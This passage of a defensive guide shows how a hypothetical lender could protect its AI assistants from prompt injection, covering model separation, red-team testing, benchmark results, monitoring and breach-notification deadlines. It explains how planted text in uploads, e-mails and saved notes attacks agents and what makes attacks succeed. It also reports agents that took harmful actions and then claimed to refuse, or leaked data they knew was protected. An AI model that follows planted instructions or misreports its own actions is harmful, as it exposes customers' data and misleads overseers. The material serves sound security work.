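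The properties are also crude. B applies equally to an agent that can read one applicant's file and one that can read 40,000. Starting a new session doesn't help if the old one saved planted text in a case note that the new one reads. An agent that can submit loans arguably has access to a sensitive system even if it sees no private data, so a team could count the same tool under B, C or both. Fernhill should use the rule to find dangerous designs early, then trace the data through any design that passes.

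### Limits of separation

Every guarantee above depends on Fernhill writing the right policies and labelling its data correctly. If the software labels case notes as trusted, for example, any outside text pasted into them will pass every check. Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping the policies up to date, because a new tool may need a new rule. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to think through such policies, but Fernhill's security team can write them.

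Hiding text from the planner can also lead to poor decisions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged by the amounts, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. No untrusted text influenced that decision and no policy forbade it, but the agent acted without reading the descriptions, which were relevant evidence.

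Open-ended requests are the hardest to fit into this design. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 43% of the time when the request specified everything, 64% when outside content supplied details such as the amount, and 88% when it determined the action itself. An underwriter who tells the assistant to "deal with this e-mail" is making the last kind of request, and the planner can't plan for it without knowing what the sender wants.

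Fernhill could have the extractor choose from a few responses, such as requesting a missing page or referring the matter to an underwriter. The applicant can then influence which response the assistant picks, so each one has to be safe even when it is the wrong choice. Without such a list, a planner may again let outside text decide what the assistant does. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task to follow a file's instructions precisely, it wrote a program in which the file's contents determined which of the available tools to use, and an attack succeeded.

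Separation also takes more computing and engineering. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the tokens an undefended agent uses. A FIDES-style design added 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. Fernhill's short tasks should need fewer extra tokens, but an answer that needs a planner and then an extractor will take longer than one from a single model. Engineers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because a CaMeL planner writes its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

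Free text remains a problem even if Fernhill separates the models carefully. An underwriter may need to know why Hale missed a payment, and no list of categories will cover every explanation. The extractor that summarises his letter can't send anything or open another file, but text hidden in the letter can still make the summary false, so the underwriter has to read the letter too.

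## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Separating the models protects Fernhill only if its engineers build the separation correctly, and one mislabeled field can undo it. To find such mistakes, the team has to attack the finished assistants, and it should do so in a copy of Fernhill's systems that holds only invented customers and delivers all e-mail to a test mailbox.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

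The team first lists the specific outcomes it won't accept, such as a changed telephone number, which software can easily check for. A goal like "the assistant resists injection" is too vague to test.

| Forbidden outcome | How the test software recognises it |
|---|---|
| Another applicant's data enters the context | Search the logged context for other test customers' details |
| Data goes to an outside address | Inspect the test mailbox and every outgoing web request |
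| Contact details change without proof of identity | Compare the database before and after |
| A file goes forward with a check missing | Compare the database before and after |
| An answer contains a link or telephone number that isn't Fernhill's | Compare with the approved list |
| A summary omits or misstates an important fact | Compare with facts the testers put in the file |

The last row is the hardest to automate because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, so someone will have to read a sample of the summaries.

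For the other rows, the software should check what the assistant did and ignore what it said. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so a tester who read only the refusal would wrongly record a pass.

The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the more resistant models took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts, but their final answers met the competition's other criteria, chiefly hiding the action, in only 24 to 46% of those cases. If a lender's assistant sends out a payslip, the data has leaked whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the rate of harmful actions is the relevant figure for lenders.

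### Planting text and marking records

The team then plants test text in every field of its inventory, including those that supposedly no assistant reads. Testers should enter the text as an outsider would, such as by uploading a PDF or submitting the form, because extraction software and filters may change it on the way in. They should also open the file later through the staff-side assistant to test for stored injection.

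Small details of the planted text affect whether an attack succeeds. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that planted text worked best against GPT-4o near the end of a tool's output. Addressing the user by the wrong name cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 23%, and naming the wrong model had about the same effect. Using another product's name for Fernhill's assistant in a test may therefore make it look safer than it is. Testers should also split an attack across several fields, because Chen and colleagues found agents particularly vulnerable to combinations, such as a forged e-mail thread in which the user seems to have approved the request.

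The made-up words used to find gaps in the inventory can also reveal leaks between customers, as can other details that occur nowhere else, such as a salary of €3,917.42. *AgentSecBench* (2026) puts a marked secret in another client's record and counts a leak if the secret appears in the answer.

Searching the model's context for another applicant's salary is a stricter test than searching its answers for the exact value. If the salary reached the model, the access controls have failed, even if the model didn't reveal it this time. Searching only the answers can miss a leak because the model may round the salary, write it in words or, as in ZombieAgent, reveal it through its choice of web addresses.

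Some of the invented customers should also resemble each other. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the look-up tool returned that customer first, older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, with no attacker involved. In separate tasks, the newest Claude and GPT models never acted when the tool reported a second match, but they went ahead at least 93% of the time when it returned one match and gave no hint of another.

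The fault is in the tool, so changing the model won't fix it. In the shop, the task completion rate stayed close to its level with one customer when the look-up asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Fernhill's support staff may search by name, so its test database should include two customers named Irene Pask.

### Ordinary work, adaptive testers and retests

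An assistant that refuses every request would pass all the tests so far, so the team also needs to run a set of ordinary tasks, with and without planted text. Attacks can also do damage without achieving their goal. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 40 kinds of task, attackers succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 8.4% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. At Fernhill, underwriters could get useless summaries of files that contain planted text.

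Testing with fixed attacks is only a start. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any one specific attack, and the adaptive-attack study by Nasr and colleagues confirmed that such results are worth little. Fernhill should give its testers the assistants' instructions, the field inventory and the logs, then let them revise their attack text after each failure. A real attacker would know less but can take years, while the testers have only a few weeks.

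The team should repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions, a tool or the extraction software changes. A more capable model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The surrounding software also affects the success rate. On a simulated Mac, Chen and colleagues' indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 38% of cases in one agent framework and 27% in another.

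Fernhill should keep every attack that has worked and rerun it in each round of testing. It also needs new attacks, because developers may have trained the latest model on the old ones. If Fernhill rents a model, it should fix the exact version where the provider allows this. Otherwise, the model may change without anyone starting a retest.

### AgentDojo's banking suite

Public benchmarks save Fernhill some work and give it a point of comparison. Researchers in this field most often cite AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues. Its banking part simulates one person's assistant, with 11 tools for jobs such as making transfers and reading files. It has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file, and nine injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as getting the assistant to send the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing each user task with each injection task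 gives 144 test cases.

In each test case, AgentDojo places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in a bill. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the accounts to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want to use a language model for this check, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool that model too.

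The benchmark has three measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The share of cases in which an agent completes its task cleanly and the share in which the attack succeeds needn't add up to 100%. Suppose an agent completes the task cleanly in 100 of 144 cases and does what the attacker wanted in 20. In the other 24 it does neither, perhaps because the planted text confused it. Reporting only the 14% attack success rate would leave out those 24 failures.

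A good score on the suite would not be enough to justify releasing Fernhill's assistants. The suite has only one bank customer, so it can't test whether a staff-side assistant would open another customer's file. According to Ma and colleagues, outside text determines details such as the amount or recipient in 11 of the 16 tasks, and in one it determines the action itself. A lender can avoid most requests like these. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adds that current benchmarks reset the context between tasks, so they can't detect data that carries over from one session to the next. Fernhill should run some of its own tests in sequence, without clearing saved notes or caches between them.

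Scores also depend on the benchmark version. AgentDojo began with 629 test cases across four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations.

### An early test of personal-data leaks

AgentDojo's original attacks could steal only data already in a source the attacker controlled. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, extended the banking suite to cover any data the agent had seen while working. They planted instructions for the agent to e-mail the user's details to an outsider. One version targeted the account balance and address, one the password alone, and two the password with other details. They ran all four versions on each of the 16 tasks, using six models that are now old.

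On average, attacks succeeded around 20% of the time against most models and about 40% of the time against Llama 4. Requests for the password alone failed on every model except Llama 4. The attack that didn't mention a password worked best overall, and succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Requests for the password along with other details often obtained only the other details. When the attacker asked for the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%, while the other four models withheld it. When the attacker asked for the password and two other items, most models disclosed the password at least occasionally.

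Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training explains why the models were less likely to disclose passwords. If so, it would do little to protect a lender like Fernhill, which mostly holds salaries, addresses and debts, because the models disclosed that kind of data much more readily. The rates may overstate how much would have reached an attacker, though, because in some of the published examples the agent states the balance in its reply, which an attacker outside the conversation would never see.

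With GPT-4o, a filter from Protect AI and repeating the user's request after each tool call each reduced the attacks' success rate to zero on the 16 tasks. Limiting the agent to the tools it needed reduced the rate to 3.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks, including some on loans and cards. On all 48 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time without a defence, and no defence stopped them all. Repeating the request lost most of its effect. The filter and the tool limit reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the filter made the agent much less useful.

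The first result is weak evidence because the test was small. The 3.1% matches two successes in 64 runs, and 16 tasks with four versions of the attack would give 64 runs. Zero successes in 64 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%, so the test couldn't distinguish a perfect defence from one that fails once in 25 attempts.

### Results on newer models

*INFUSE*, a more recent paper, scored the same attack runs in two ways. Across the models tested, 19.6% of runs were counted as compromising the agent when a language model judged them, and 15.4% when fixed rules were applied. The gap of about four points is due to the scoring method alone. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.4% to 41.9%.

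Chen and colleagues report higher rates. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's toolkit and more than a quarter of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. But they used an automated attacker to refine the attacks in advance, and some of the attacks altered the agent's tools, which a loan applicant normally can't do. Attacks placed as text in ordinary data succeeded less often.

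Their benchmark includes 200 indirect attacks on a simulated brokerage assistant, such as planted text meant to change the stock in an order or send a client's portfolio to a stranger. Agents were generally harder to attack in financial environments such as PayPal than in e-mail and calendars. Fernhill's assistants do financial work but get much of their outside text by e-mail, so the lower attack success rates in financial environments may not apply to them.

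The TELUS Digital test of 24 models set up as banking assistants used direct attacks, as did FinVault, the finance benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Leal (2026) reports in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* that success rates ranged from 1% to over 64% and that the most effective kinds of attack averaged above 30%.

Leal's article is useful as a warning but poor evidence for choosing a model. It doesn't give each model's result or the number of attempts. Its examples of successful attacks include invented customer testimonials, which are undesirable but leak nobody's data. Leal's employer, TELUS Digital, provides services to other firms, so it has an interest in persuading banks that their chatbots need improvement. Leal also configured the tested models, so the headline's reference to "banking chatbots" doesn't mean that 24 real banks were vulnerable.

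### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose Fernhill's testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

If every attempted attack fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. Fernhill would therefore need about 3,000 failed attempts, with no successes, to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

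A rate of 1% is high if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Sending those attempts as two-cent transfers would cost €2.

Real attempts aren't independent, and FinVault shows how much this can matter. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each of 107 weaknesses. The third column of the table gives the result expected if the eight attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average rate.

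| Model | Average success per attempt | At least one success in eight, if independent | At least one success in eight, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 99.6% | 86% |

The observed figures are lower because successes cluster. Several techniques worked against some weaknesses, while none worked against others. Haiku was safer against a single attempt and Sonnet was safer against all eight, so the better choice depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

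Clustering can also make test results far too reassuring. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of ten pieces of text, each run 30 times, and the wording alone decides whether an attack works. The team has then effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%. Repeated runs are still useful because the same text may work only sometimes, but they can't replace testing new wording.

Attackers also learn from each other. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one template worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant had supplied every example of it. Attacks that had once succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who buys a proven text therefore has much better odds than 1%. Sending a bad text repeatedly may never work.

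A test report should state how many different attack texts the testers used, how many times they ran each one, what they knew about the defence and how the software scored the results. Any upper bound it gives on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like the ones they tried.

### What to log

Some attacks will get past the tests, so Fernhill needs records that show what its live assistants did. For each conversation, it should log

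- the logged-in user, the open application, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools;
- the complete context, with the record, field and author of each passage;
- every tool call with its details and result, including calls the software refused;
- the answer as the user saw it, and every e-mail and web request that followed;
- any approval, with the name of the person who gave it and exactly what they approved.

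The model's own account of its reasoning can't replace testing and monitoring. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that recognised they shouldn't disclose something, such as an internal risk flag on a customer, but disclosed it anyway in their messages or tool calls.

The log will contain payslips, bank transactions and everything else that Fernhill is trying to protect. Few people should have access to it, and Fernhill should delete it on a schedule. The log will also contain any text an attacker planted. If the security team uses a language model to search the log, that model also reads outside text, so it shouldn't have tools that send or change anything.

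### Which changes suggest an attack

According to Blue41, an assistant may be compromised if it starts adding outside links, leaving out information it normally shows, answering in an unusual pattern, reading unexpected data or calling tools in unusual ways. At Fernhill, these changes could look as follows.

| Change | Possible cause | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a summary leads to an e-mail | Text in the file triggered the tool | The underwriter asked for both |
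| The database refuses a request for another applicant's record | Text in the file, or a customer probing for access | A bug in a new tool |
| The software removes a strange telephone number from an answer | An attempt to make the customer ring a fraudster | The employer's number in a letter |
| A list of transactions leaves one out | Text in that transaction told the model to hide it | The model made a mistake |
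| The same odd passage appears in several applications | Applicants are sharing an attack | A broker's standard wording |

A refused request for someone else's record deserves immediate attention, because a correctly built customer assistant should never make one. Fernhill can also keep a few of its marked fake customers in the live database. No employee has a reason to open those files, so if one appears in an assistant's context, that is a strong sign that something is searching too widely. This won't detect an attack that stays within one applicant's file.

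There is little evidence on how well monitoring works. Blue41 sells monitoring but gives no detection rate. Yang and colleagues tested three general safety classifiers on FinVault. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. If Fernhill's underwriters make 300 requests a day, that rate would produce about 90 false alarms daily. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 12% of legitimate requests but caught only 22% of attacks. These classifiers look for harmful content in general, so a monitor built around Fernhill's own tools might do better. However, nobody seems to have published a test of such a monitor at a lender.

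Some data thefts will look like ordinary work to any monitor. Chen and colleagues found data theft the hardest attack to stop at the level of the agent's software, because reading and copying a file are the same operations whether or not the purpose is honest. Fernhill's narrow tools help because a monitor has far fewer kinds of normal behaviour to cover when an assistant can send only six prewritten messages.

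### Responding to a suspected leak

If an underwriter reports that the staff-side assistant prepared an odd e-mail while summarising Victor Hale's file, Fernhill should first disable the tools that send or change anything, for every user. It can do this without switching off the whole assistant if it has built a separate switch for each tool. It should also hold any unsent messages and be ready to handle changes of address by hand.

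Next, the team preserves the evidence by suspending scheduled deletion and copying the full context, the original upload, the log, any saved notes and caches, and the exact versions of the model and instructions. An employee who deletes the suspicious document before the team copies it may destroy the only record of the attack.

The team can then use the recorded sources of the passages in the preserved context to trace the planted text to a field and an author. The recorded author may be innocent, as when a bank statement contains a stranger's payment reference. The team then searches for copies in case notes, document indexes and other applications. Searching for the exact words will miss paraphrases, so the record of which outside text went into each note is a better guide.

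An assistant that refused the attack may still have left the text in place. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents by planting instructions in their saved files. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised one attack and refused to act on it but left the user to delete the text, so it carried over into later sessions. GPT-5.2 moved planted text to a different file without identifying it as malicious. Fernhill's own software should delete the text after the team has made its copies.

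To find the affected customers, the team lists every conversation whose context contained the planted text, then every customer whose data was in those contexts or in later tool results. This list includes everyone whose data the attack could have exposed through the assistant. The team then checks outgoing e-mails and web requests to identify the customers whose data probably leaked. Fernhill should also look for customers who received a false answer, since they may need a warning about a fraudster even if no data leaked. Loan decisions based on a false summary need another review.

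Before turning the tools back on, the team replays the preserved context against the repaired assistant in the test system. If the attack originally worked one time in 20, one clean replay proves little, so the team should run the replay at least 60 times, then add it to the permanent tests.

### Notification deadlines

Legal deadlines may start running before the team knows how the attack worked. Three regulations are relevant to many lenders: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures and attacks at financial firms.

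| Rule | When it applies | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| Safeguards Rule, 16 CFR 314.4(j) | Unauthorised acquisition of at least 500 consumers' unencrypted information | Federal Trade Commission | As soon as possible, and within 30 days of discovery |
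| DORA, first notice | A major incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| DORA, intermediate report | The same incident | Financial supervisor | 72 hours after the first notice |
| DORA, final report | The same incident | Financial supervisor | One month after the latest intermediate report |

Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/301 sets DORA's reporting deadlines. If a firm classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, it has four hours from the classification to send its initial notification. DORA covers banks and payment firms, among others, but a lender that is neither may fall outside it. In the US, the Safeguards Rule applies to lenders and other financial firms under the Federal Trade Commission's authority, while banks have their own regulators. State laws separately require firms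 to notify customers, which is why Meta wrote to Nebraska about the Instagram takeovers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96, and requiring firms to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause high risk. Fernhill should check whether the proposal has become law before relying on the longer period. Under the existing text, a firm that doesn't yet have all the facts must still report by the deadline, but it can provide the information in stages.

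The Safeguards Rule's exception for encrypted information is unlikely to help, because an assistant leaks customer data, such as a salary, as readable text. The rule also presumes that someone who gained unauthorised access to unencrypted information acquired it, unless the firm has reliable evidence that they didn't and couldn't reasonably have done so. Fernhill's log could provide that evidence. Without the log, Fernhill may be unable to show which of the files available to the assistant an attacker didn't take.
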